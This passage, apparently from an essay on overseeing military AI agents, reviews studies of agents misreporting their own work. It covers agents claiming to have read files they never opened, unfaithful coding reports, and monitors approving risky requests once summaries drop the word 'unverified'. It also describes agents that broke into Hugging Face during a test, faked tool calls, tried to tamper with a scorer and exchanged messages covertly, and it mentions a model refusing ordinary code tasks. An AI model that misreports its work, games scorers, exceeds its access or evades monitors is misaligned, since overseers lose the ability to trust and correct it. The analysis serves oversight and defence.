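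In the case of the coalition's freighter, the agent's notes might include a remark that the commander already suspects the ship. The agent might then conclude that the ship is carrying weapons, citing its route and how low it sits in the water. If the overseer confirms both details and approves the report, the commander receives their own suspicion back as a finding.

People do this as well, and will sincerely credit a hunch to reasons they thought of later. But while an analyst can't unhear a commander's opinion, an overseer can delete it from an agent's input, run the task again and see whether the conclusion changes. A few such reruns are better evidence of what drove the answer than any explanation the agent could write. The stated reasons are still useful because they include claims that someone can check, and a false one is a good reason to reject the report.

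### Reports from an interested party

So far the errors have had no purpose behind them. Human reporters often want something, and economists have a standard model of how much a listener can learn from them. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, considered a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and who would like the receiver to act a little differently from how the receiver would choose to act. Messages cost nothing and the receiver can't verify them, which is why economists call this cheap talk. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof, but the result stands.)

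A scout observes a threat whose level is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The commander wants a response that matches the threat. The scout, who is closer to the enemy, wants a response 0.1 higher. If the commander believed exact numbers, a scout who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. A commander who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the scout would add 0.2, and so on until the commander could learn nothing from the numbers.

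A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the scout says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at some level t. On hearing "low", the commander's best response is the middle of the low range, t/2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the high range, (1 + t)/2. A scout who sees a threat of exactly t must have no preference between the two words, or the line would move. That scout wants a response of t + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the commander's two responses:

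t + 0.1 = (2t + 1)/4, so t = 0.3.

The commander responds at 0.15 to "low" and at 0.65 to "high". A scout at the line between them wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The commander can believe at most two messages, because each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and there is only 1 to divide. Two messages still cut the commander's typical error from about 0.29 to 0.18. If the bias reaches 0.25, the commander can learn nothing from any message.

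"Low" narrows the threat to between 0 and 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to between 0.3 and 1. The ranges are unequal because a report that goes against the reporter's interest is more informative.

Developers train language models partly by grading their answers and adjusting the models toward answers that earn higher grades. If graders prefer firm answers, training will favour firmness, much as a biased sender would, and the reader often can't verify the result. But the scout cares about what the commander does and picks words by anticipating the commander's reaction, whereas developers grade the message itself, long before any commander reads it. The commander also knows the size of the scout's bias, while an overseer doesn't know the size of a model's, which may differ from one topic to the next.

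In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role in almost 40,000 trials and told them the true state, their bias and how they would be scored. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, close to the scout's, they reported a threat of 0.50 as 0.62. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, whereas theory allows only two messages at that bias, one for states below 0.26 and one for states above it. Instructions to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

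Lack of ability does not explain this. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the reasoning models often stated the correct ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in at least 84 per cent of its messages. The older chat models essentially never did. However, vagueness would not have benefited the models, because the simulated receiver had already learned to correct for the exaggeration. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show what models would do when vagueness is to their advantage. The bias was also written into the instructions, whereas a bias left over from training would be invisible to the overseer and perhaps inconsistent.

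Human senders in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, according to research reviewed by Hasani Balyani and colleagues. Real subordinates have more at stake than laboratory subjects. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study for the US Army War College, describes officers who routinely certified that their units had met requirements when they had not, because headquarters demanded more than anyone had time to do. A commander can remove much of the motive by cutting the requirements, and can encourage officers to report bad news by not punishing those who do. A model's slant does not respond to the commander's conduct in the same way, and only the developer can retrain the model.

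One remedy, a complete activity log written by separate software and open to the overseer, works on both. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. The log moves an agent's statements about its own work some way from the first situation toward the second, but it doesn't do this for statements about the enemy.

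### Witness or instrument

These differences bear on a disagreement about what a machine report is. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people check what others tell them rather than simply believing it. They judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the content fits with what they already believe. People can trust each other as much as they do because this checking goes on in the background.

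Some of that checking still works on an agent. Competence matters, and an officer who knows the strait will notice a claim that makes no sense there. But the question of goodwill has no obvious answer for a model, and a reader who asks it anyway will probably judge by tone, which developers have trained to be pleasant. A language model is also very good at producing text that fits its surroundings, so its false claims are likely to be plausible and the check on content is weaker than usual.

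The alternative is to treat the output like a gauge reading and judge its accuracy without asking about motive. A navigator using a depth sounder wants to know how far off it usually is, in what waters, and when someone last checked it. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, takes a step in this direction by defining trust in AI as expectations about performance, with no assumption about motive. The research on calibration fits this view, and so do the models that added a constant bias to every answer, because a user with enough past readings can correct for both miscalibration and constant bias.

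Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, accepts past reliability as a standard for systems that identify vehicles, because someone can check the identification and retrain the system if it was wrong. He rejects it for forecasts and plans, because even the best available plan can fail, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence. He wants commanders to judge instead whether the people, tools and data together suit their environment, and he compares the resulting trust to the trust people have in their own senses. This is reasonable advice for designing a headquarters, but it is of little use to an officer who has eight minutes to decide about an approaching boat.

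That officer should treat the two halves of a report differently. Suppose the agent writes "fast attack craft, 90 per cent; intends to attack, 90 per cent". If the navy has records of 500 earlier contacts that the same model classified in similar waters, the officer can look up how often "90 per cent" was right and treat the first number as a measurement. For the second number, there may be only a handful of past cases, and in most of them nobody learned what the crew intended, so the officer should decide as if the agent had left that number out.

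## How accurately agents report their own work

An officer with eight minutes may be able to check whether the agent ran the search it mentions, but not what the crew of an approaching boat intends. If the agent's activity log is complete, an overseer could fully check what the agent says about its own work, which is possible for few of its other statements. Researchers have checked such reports from agents that review documents and write software, none of them military, and many of the reports failed.

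### Files the agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures this most directly. It tested twelve models on OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that each gave the agent a collection of files and asked for a short brief on it. The agent had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), inspect the configuration of a computer infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs before sign-off (240), or plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519). The tools worked, no files were hidden, and each collection was small enough for the eight proprietary models to process at once. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to report how they had scoped their review.

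Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs. A program used each run's log to identify which files the agent had touched. A file counted as touched if a line unique to it appeared in the output of a tool used by the agent or by any helper agent it had started. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final report with the list of untouched files. It labelled the run an admission if the report disclosed that the agent had skipped files, an omission if the report didn't mention this, and an overclaim if the agent said it had read files it never opened.

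The agents failed to read at least one line of every file, a very low bar, in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent). In 622 of those runs (80.4 per cent), the report gave a misleading account of what the agent had read, with 409 overclaims and 213 omissions. These misleading reports made up 55 per cent of all reports.

| Model (100 runs each, Gemini 40) | Touched every file | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
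|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
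| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims, but only because it usually said nothing about the files it had skipped. Counting only false claims would make it look like the most honest of the twelve models. Claude Opus 5 always addressed the files it had skipped, but it made false claims about them more often than it admitted skipping them. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were more honest about incomplete reviews.

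Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra made a subtler overclaim about the payments service, writing that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but a program can compile a file without the agent reading it, and the agent had seen text from only 136 modules. The agents could always have reported honestly, as Claude Opus 5 did in one run. It read 74 proofs line by line, gave that number, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

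### Overclaims, omissions, hallucinations and lies

Suppose the agent on the night watch tells its officer that allied reporting shows no match for the approaching vessel. If its log contains no search of allied reporting, the statement is an overclaim. If it searched only one of three allied databases and wrote "no match found", the wording is defensible, but the officer will assume a fuller search, so this is an omission. If the agent adds that the vessel belongs to a smuggling ring, and nothing it read mentions a ring, that is a hallucination. To catch the hallucination, someone has to compare the statement with the sources or with the facts about the vessel, because the agent's list of completed actions won't show whether the statement is supported.

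An overclaim is a lie only if the agent believes the statement is false and means to deceive. The agent might instead have lost track of a long task. OverclaimBench doesn't try to distinguish these cases, because it compares a report with a log, and both are the same whether or not the agent meant to deceive. This suits an overseer, who needs to know whether the reported search took place and can act on the answer without knowing why the agent got it wrong. Asking the agent about its motives would produce another report, and models' explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong.

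Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the misleading reports, but tested neither. Graders who see only a final report may reward a convincing summary over an honest admission of failure. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always finished them, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. OpenAI blamed its graders for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by training GPT-5 on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

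### What the agents missed

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as stored card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents missed 58.2 per cent of the defects in runs with an overclaim and 32.4 per cent in runs where they touched every file.

Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the evidence, and their false claims did not cause the misses. They reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had read all the evidence for them and 1.8 per cent when they hadn't. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects than runs that overclaimed, 76.8 per cent, partly because many of them came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. But readers of those reports knew that the job was unfinished, whereas an overclaim gives readers a reason to stop looking.

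For instance, Claude Fable 5 opened 78 of the 100 infrastructure files, reported that it had read them all, and missed the disabled fraud alarm, which was in one of the other 22. If an agent reviewing a target database overnight for stale entries behaved the same way, it could skip the entry for a school and still tell the planners that the whole database was current. No published test shows that a military agent would do this, but the planners could not rule it out from the agent's report alone.

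Even a true claim to have read everything is also weak evidence that an agent found every defect, since runs that opened every file still missed about a third of them. Of these runs, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines. Others read the defect but didn't notice it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, without flagging the change, and certified the proof. The model may have been recalling the standard argument instead of checking the one it was given.

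One way to leave fewer files unread is to divide the work among several agents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, in which they told six models either to use helper agents or to do all the work themselves. With helpers, the share of files touched rose from 86.9 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 per cent. But when a review was incomplete, the report was misleading 93.8 per cent of the time with helpers, compared with 80.7 per cent without them.

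Delegation still reduced misleading reports from 46 per cent of all runs to about 30, because incomplete reviews became much rarer, falling from 342 to 195 out of 600. An overseer should prefer the helpers but expect almost no warning when they leave something out.

### Reports from ordinary work

Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Records of ordinary work avoid that bias but have others.

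Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 developer sessions with coding agents and used GPT-5.4 to look for episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58 per cent involved an agent misreporting its own work. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed. Complaints became rarer over the period, but a growing share of them involved misreporting.

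In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, whether or not a user had complained, so that they could catch false reports nobody had noticed. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. Yang and colleagues caution that this figure describes their sample and does not estimate how common such reports are in general.

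They also examined 339 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. In 69.3 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing much real work. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". It had run a real health check, but on the previous version, which was still running. An overseer who looked in the log for a health check would have found one and been satisfied.

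Resolving such a problem after a challenge took a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time and an average of 12.7, not counting the time the user spent before replying. By comparison, the officer watching the fast vessel has eight minutes in total.

Even an accurate report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs across 5,851 sessions and about 356,000 logged actions. On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions. This figure mostly reflects how short the reports are, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median report made four claims, and the median session had 59 actions. A report with four claims about 59 actions could score no more than 7 per cent, even if every claim were true.

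Their result on plans is more worrying for oversight. The agents abandoned about 28 per cent of the steps they had announced. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report tended to follow the log, but the further it had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan. The comparison is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types. If military agents do the same, a report that matches the approved plan is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent followed it, because an agent that abandoned the plan might write the same report. A commander would most need to check the log when the agent had strayed, but the report might then give no reason to do so.

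Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent mishandling a delegated task. In 10.3 per cent of these, the agent had misrepresented what it did. People post about what annoys them, so Mittal and colleagues don't treat this as a measure of how often it happens. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated 23 kinds of failure for seriousness and for how easy they were to notice. Users generally rated the more serious kinds as harder to notice, and false accounts of completed work were among those they rated both serious and hard to notice.

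These studies are only partly independent because their data overlap. Yang and colleagues drew their sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers volunteered, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of theirs from it. Yang and colleagues also used Tang and colleagues' list as the starting point for finding their 339 admitted claims. If SWE-chat's developers or agents are unusual, all three results will be skewed.

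### Tying each claim to its evidence

The "receipts" that Sánchez wants for every claim exist in prototype. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that runs beside an agent and copies its messages, its commands and their results. A second AI agent groups these records into pieces of work and adds labelled links between them. A link might show that a command produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a table supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the original output.

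The copied records deserve more trust than the links. Kim and colleagues stress that the records stand on their own, while the structure built over them is the second agent's interpretation. A reviewer who accepts a link labelled "supports" without checking the records behind it is relying on the second agent's account instead of the first's.

Suppose an AI agent keeping night watch on a ship sends its officer three sentences about an approaching vessel, and the officer opens the record each one is based on.

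| Agent's statement | Record behind it | What the officer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked all three allied feeds." | Feeds A and B returned results at 02:14. The query to feed C timed out. | The statement is an overclaim, since the agent got results from two feeds. |
| "None of them shows a vessel at this position." | A and B list nothing within two miles. | This holds for A and B at 02:14. Nothing is known about C. |
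| "The contact is not a friendly ship." | No further record. | This is an inference from two feeds, and the agent has presented it as a finding. |

The officer can now have someone query feed C again, which takes seconds. The agent could have written a better report: "Feeds A and B show no vessel here. Feed C timed out. A friendly ship is not ruled out." Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of report, in which the agent states what it checked and under what conditions, points to the record, and lists what remains unresolved.

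Now suppose feed C comes back and also shows nothing. Every statement about the agent's work has a record behind it, but the vessel may still be friendly, because its crew may have switched off the transponder or the feeds may be an hour old. The record proves only that the queries returned nothing, not that no friendly ship was there. It has no entry for a fourth source that the agent never thought to query. It can show that the agent received a document but not that the agent understood it, as the runs that certified the faulty proof demonstrate.

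Separate software also has to write the log, in a place the agent cannot alter, because the agent may tamper with it. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some of those agents expected a scorer to read the transcripts and had experimented with tampering.

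Few officers will have time to read such a log, but a program can. Yang and colleagues built a detector on the model GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the preceding record. It flagged 87 per cent of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model flagged 60 per cent of them. The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, so a report with no flags may still contain some.

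### Objections to these numbers

A competent analyst may search a large collection for key terms and read only the hits, and it would be unfair to call an agent dishonest for doing the same. OverclaimBench mostly avoids this by counting disclosure of a selective search as an admission. The charge of unfairness is stronger for omissions, since an agent may have treated a brief that doesn't mention unread files as an ordinary brief. However, the prompts asked for the scope of the review, and even if every omission is excused, 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs contained an explicit false claim.

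Another worry is that a model sorted the reports, since model judges can be unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model judge agreed with hand coding on only 56 per cent of 99 sampled claims, and most disagreements favoured the agent. They therefore drew no conclusion from its finding that 35.3 per cent of claims were unsupported. The judge in OverclaimBench had a simpler task, because it received the list of untouched files and only had to decide whether the report disclosed them. Smyth and colleagues ran it eight more times on every incomplete run, and all eight verdicts matched in 91.1 per cent of cases. But they did not compare its verdicts with those of human raters, so it could be consistently wrong. The 67.9 per cent figure doesn't depend on the judge.

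The ranking of models is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic made the judge and three of the models it judged, while Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

The largest gap is between software and military work. Smyth and colleagues tested models from the three companies whose products GenAI.mil offers (Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok), but the military versions and their instructions may differ. Military tasks also vary in how much an agent could skip, from very little in a spot report drawn from two documents to far more than in any OverclaimBench task in a review of thousands of intelligence files. It would be wrong to assume either that 80 per cent of incomplete military reviews will be misleading or that military users won't face the problem.

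It is unclear whether any armed force has published a comparable measurement. Smyth and colleagues cite none in their review of earlier work, but this is weak evidence, since they were surveying research on software agents and a military might classify such figures. A headquarters whose agents keep logs could produce the most basic figure itself by randomly sampling completed reviews and counting how many of the files each agent said it had read appear in its log. This can be done without using a model as judge, and the files can stay on site.

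## How agents come to accept false information

An agent can report every step of its work truthfully, backed by a complete log, and still be wrong because its sources were false or it drew a bad conclusion from true ones.

### Choosing what to read

The risk of accepting false information begins when the agent chooses its sources. An adversary can put a decoy in front of a camera, broadcast a false identity for a ship, forge a document, or leave a genuine but misleading one where the other side will find it. These tricks also work on people, but an agent that chooses its own sources gives the adversary more places to try them.

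An adversary who wants to deceive an agent with three assigned feeds has to get false information into one of them. If the agent is also allowed to search public websites, the adversary only has to publish something a search is likely to return, which requires no access to any military system. One false item can also lead to more. An agent that has stored "the freighter may carry weapons" will search for weapons and tend to find material that fits. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, attackers who get false material into an agent's memory can also steer its answers and actions in later sessions. An officer who starts a new session may therefore still be working with a deceived agent.

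An agent that is free to query a second radar may catch a decoy that fooled the first, so restricting agents to fixed feeds isn't clearly safer. A headquarters could instead let the agent read widely and require it to name, in every proposal, any source it used that outsiders can write to.

### Where the doubt drops out

Even if an agent correctly marks a claim as doubtful, a later summary can drop the mark. Hu (2026) tested this in *Silence Is Endorsement* with software agents handling office requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard. Each request came with a note that another agent claimed it was authorised and that the claim was unverified. Even with nobody attacking the system, ordinary summarising programs turned this into a flat statement of authorisation in 10 to 13 per cent of their outputs. Programs that compress text for storage in memory did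 so in 36 to 90 per cent, depending on the model.

When a note loses the word "unverified", a model reading it can approve risky requests it would otherwise refuse. Hu gave the notes to eleven models acting as monitors, which approve or refuse actions. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5 per cent of the risky requests when the note included the word and 60 per cent when it didn't. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 9 and 98 per cent. In all eleven models, the approval rate for a bare claim of authorisation was within six percentage points of the rate for a claim marked as verified. Some models ignored the warning, and Mistral-7B approved every risky request with or without it.

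Preserving the warning also had a drawback, because it made monitors more cautious about all requests without making them better at telling safe ones from risky ones. In a test of the whole chain, three monitors that saw the warning approved almost none of the risky requests but refused between 47 and 100 per cent of the safe ones. After the summary and memory steps, they refused no safe requests but approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky ones.

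On the night watch, "possible fast attack craft, one radar return" could become "fast attack craft" in the same way. If each of five successive summaries had a 12 per cent chance of dropping the word "possible", the word would still be there after the fifth about 53 per cent of the time. One pass through even the best of Hu's memory programs would reduce that to about a third.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed text through chains of 100 AI retellings and found that names and places lasted while hedges and quotations soon disappeared. A budget that was "likely to increase" could become one that would increase. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing. The reader therefore gets a report that sounds well informed but lacks the details needed to judge it.

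One remedy is to have agents write each summary from the original record rather than from an earlier summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss in such chains to summarising summaries, and eliminated it with this change. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) found that compressed reports preserve doubt better when the system explicitly records how sure the source was. Hu proposes storing the verification status as separate data attached to the claim, so that no program can remove it by paraphrasing. Simply telling monitors to reject unverified claims was unreliable, because some models still approved them and others began refusing legitimate requests.

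It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined the summaries that agents write for their successors when they run out of working memory. Permissions that the record did not support appeared in 0.1 per cent of one model's summaries and 1.3 per cent of another's. Unsupported restrictions were more common, at 1.2 and 2.4 per cent, but had only a weak effect on the successor's behaviour. These rates are not directly comparable with Hu's figure, which is the chance that an existing warning disappears, because Chu counted unsupported rules across all summaries. Intelligence files contain many doubtful claims, so Hu's situation is probably closer to conditions in a headquarters, though neither study tested reports about the physical world.

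### True statements, unsupported conclusions

An agent can connect true statements wrongly, even if every caveat is kept. Hu, He and colleagues (2026; a different Hu) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 Twitter rumours about six news events of 2014 and 2015. For each rumour, a system built on GPT-4.1-mini selected true material and arranged it into a short series of posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. The system checked each post against the source record.

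Fourteen models then read the posts as analysts. Before seeing the rumour, each model reported what it had concluded and how confident it was. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. The researchers ran this five times for each combination of rumour and model.

One series of posts, about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, mentioned a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In a series about the siege of a Sydney café, a count of 13 people became 13 hostages.

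Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. Claude 3 Haiku accepted the most, at 91.5 per cent, and the much newer Claude 4.5 Haiku, from October 2025, accepted the fewest, at 42.4 per cent. Both are small Anthropic models. Larger models did better within the GPT-4.1 family but worse within Qwen2.5, so size alone does not protect a model. The study included none of the leading models of 2026, which may be harder to mislead.

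Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the study measures belief without adequate support, which is not always false. A related experiment with three models and 158 of the rumours suggests that the models accepted rumours mostly because of the posts, rather than merely because they were asked about them. When shown posts generated from the original material, with real names included, the models accepted between 57 and 89 per cent of the rumours. Without posts, they accepted at most 5.5 per cent when told to judge by the evidence supplied, and at most 19.8 per cent when told to use their general knowledge.

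Further review helped little. When five runs of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60 to 75 per cent of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate judge, a small DeepSeek model that saw the original posts and all five reports, accepted 58 to 70 per cent. The five runs had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

Checking each fact separately can't catch this error, because every fact is true and no post states the false connection between them. Suppose an agent investigating the coalition's freighter finds that the ship called at a port in March, that an arms shipment passed through the port that month, and that the ship later switched off its transponder for six hours. A careful officer could confirm all three facts, but none of them shows that the arms went aboard.

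Removing the most suspicious item does not solve the problem either. In tests on six models, Hu and colleagues deleted the post that most increased belief in the rumour when read alone. This reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5 per cent of the series, against 4.8 per cent when they deleted another post at random. But when they moved the same posts into ordinary reporting about the event, belief in the rumour did not consistently rise, so the effect depended on the surrounding posts.

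Agents also make such connections when nobody is trying to mislead them. Hu and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude agent decided that a real company was part of an authorised security exercise. The agent had correctly observed that the company's name resembled the fictional target's and that it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network, but these observations did not amount to permission.

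### A monitor for unsupported connections

Hu and colleagues propose a program, Grounded Monitor, to detect this gap. A model classifies each post by whether it would establish the claim by itself, only makes the claim more plausible, counts against it, or is irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none establishes it.

It is good at noticing that someone has arranged posts around a claim, flagging 91.1 per cent of the arranged series and only 4.4 per cent of series that listed ordinary reports in chronological order. It is much worse at distinguishing true claims from rumours when someone has arranged the posts for both. In 61.2 per cent of the series built around true claims, it found no post that established the claim.

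This is partly because the monitor judges posts one at a time. Two radar positions taken a minute apart establish a vessel's speed, but neither does alone, so the monitor would treat the speed as unsupported. Military conclusions often combine sources this way, and an officer who received an alarm for each one would probably soon ignore the alarms.

The monitor's reported benefit is also smaller than it looks. Four small models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims with and without the monitor's help. Their accuracy rose by 11 to 29 percentage points when the posts used real names, and by 6 to 14 points when the researchers replaced the names and regenerated the posts. But answering "uncertain" to a rumour counted as correct, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66.4 per cent. With the monitor's help, the models scored between 68.3 and 76.8 per cent on the invented names, and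 each scored lower on the real ones. The researchers also introduced the "uncertain" answer and the warning together, so the improvement could have come from either or both.

A headquarters could adopt a simpler idea from the same study and record the connections that the agent itself added. The freighter report would then include the sentence "The arms were loaded onto this ship (inferred; no source reports it)," giving the officer a specific claim to check.

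### Claims that agents confirm for one another

An agent may also accept a claim because other agents vouch for it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) analyses two incidents that year in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the clearest example, from the July test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents organised much of their work around the belief that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks as intended. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

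The belief came from a research paper about the test. One agent asserted it and another confirmed it, but in the episodes Simon reviews, the confirming agents had not seen the scorer read anything. They had learned some facts about the scorer, but those facts did not establish the belief. As more agents agreed, the belief appeared to have many independent sources, although the paper was still the only evidence for it.

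Some agents worried about whom to trust, and about nineteen of them posted cryptographic keys, which let others verify who had sent a message. But a valid signature proves only who made a claim, not that the claim is true. Simon suggests that better authentication could even help a false claim spread, because readers would know that it came from the agent named on it.

Simon, who spent years studying rumours in human crises, sees the same pattern there. When three Israeli teenagers were kidnapped and a military gag order cut off official news, rumours spread through WhatsApp. One gained credibility because its wording resembled a statement from the military spokesperson, much as the ship report did from its standard format. Officials did not correct a single rumour during the operation. During the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, by contrast, people on Twitter checked claims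 against what they could see. Simon concludes that a crowd's ability to correct itself depends partly on whether its members can check claims and have a reason to.

That condition applies well to agents, but other parts of the comparison are weaker. Witnesses around a shopping mall stand in different places and see different things, whereas many of the agents ran on the same few models and relied on the same paper. A second agent's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a second bystander's. The agents' mistake also differed from a typical rumour because it began with a document they had some reason to trust. In that respect, it is closer to the Minab planners' reliance on an official database with outdated information about the site. Simon found it very hard to trace WhatsApp messages to their origin, but METR could use the agents' recorded messages and reasoning to trace their belief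 to the paper.

The evidence doesn't show whether agents are more credulous than people. Simon worked from published accounts because the full transcripts remain sealed, and nobody has measured how often the agents corrected a wrong claim. METR's investigators had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, the episode suggests that in the chain of planning agents at several levels of command, an agent that writes "confirmed" should have to name an observation of its own. If it doesn't, the overseer should assume it is only repeating a claim.

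### Provenance tags in memory

When a source turns out to be false, somebody has to find everything the agent concluded from it. Provenance tags, which are records attached to each entry in the agent's memory, make this possible. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends recording what prompted the agent to retrieve an entry, where the entry originally came from, whether it is still valid, and which later claims and actions it affected.

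On the night watch, the tag on "fast attack craft" would point back to the radar return and its time, and forward to the proposal to fire warning shots. If an engineer finds that the radar has been faulty since midnight, a program can find every entry that came from it after midnight and follow the links to the classification and the proposal. Without the links, someone would have to search the memory for anything that seems related, and could miss the proposal or wrongly remove an accurate report about another vessel.

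Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace the idea to the "truth maintenance" systems that Doyle described in 1979. Those systems recorded the justification for each belief and, when a justification failed, withdrew support from the beliefs that depended on it. The paper's own system applies this to an agent's written memories. A language model selects the stored entry that new evidence replaces. The program then marks that entry as superseded, marks claims that relied on it as needing verification, and keeps decisions based on those claims as history only.

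The method deletes nothing. In tests, a rival method that overwrote old memories gave wrong answers to 58 of 100 questions about the past. Investigators looking into a mistaken strike would need to know what the database contained at the time of the strike, including its errors.

Wang and colleagues' system made 3 errors on 300 questions, against 29 for the best rival. But most of the gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Turning off the tracing of dependent entries raised errors only from 3 to 11, which could be chance. Each test case had just six old memories, so the model could usually see the new evidence and the affected entries together even without tracing. Tracing might matter more in a memory with thousands of entries, but this is untested. The cases also covered only facts that had gone out of date, such as a hotel that had since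 sold out, and didn't include sources that were false from the start.

### Conclusions that rest on several sources

Withdrawal is harder when a conclusion has more than one source, because the tag must record how the sources combine to support it. In de Kleer's 1986 version of truth maintenance, the program does this by storing every set of assumptions that would be enough to support each conclusion. When a source fails, the program removes every set that includes it, and the conclusion stands if any set remains.

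| Conclusion | Sources that are enough | If the radar proves faulty |
|---|---|---|
| "A vessel is approaching." | The radar alone, or the lookout alone | The conclusion stands on the lookout's sighting. |
| "It is the boat that left the naval base at midnight." | The radar track and the harbour report together | The conclusion loses its support, although the harbour report may be true. |

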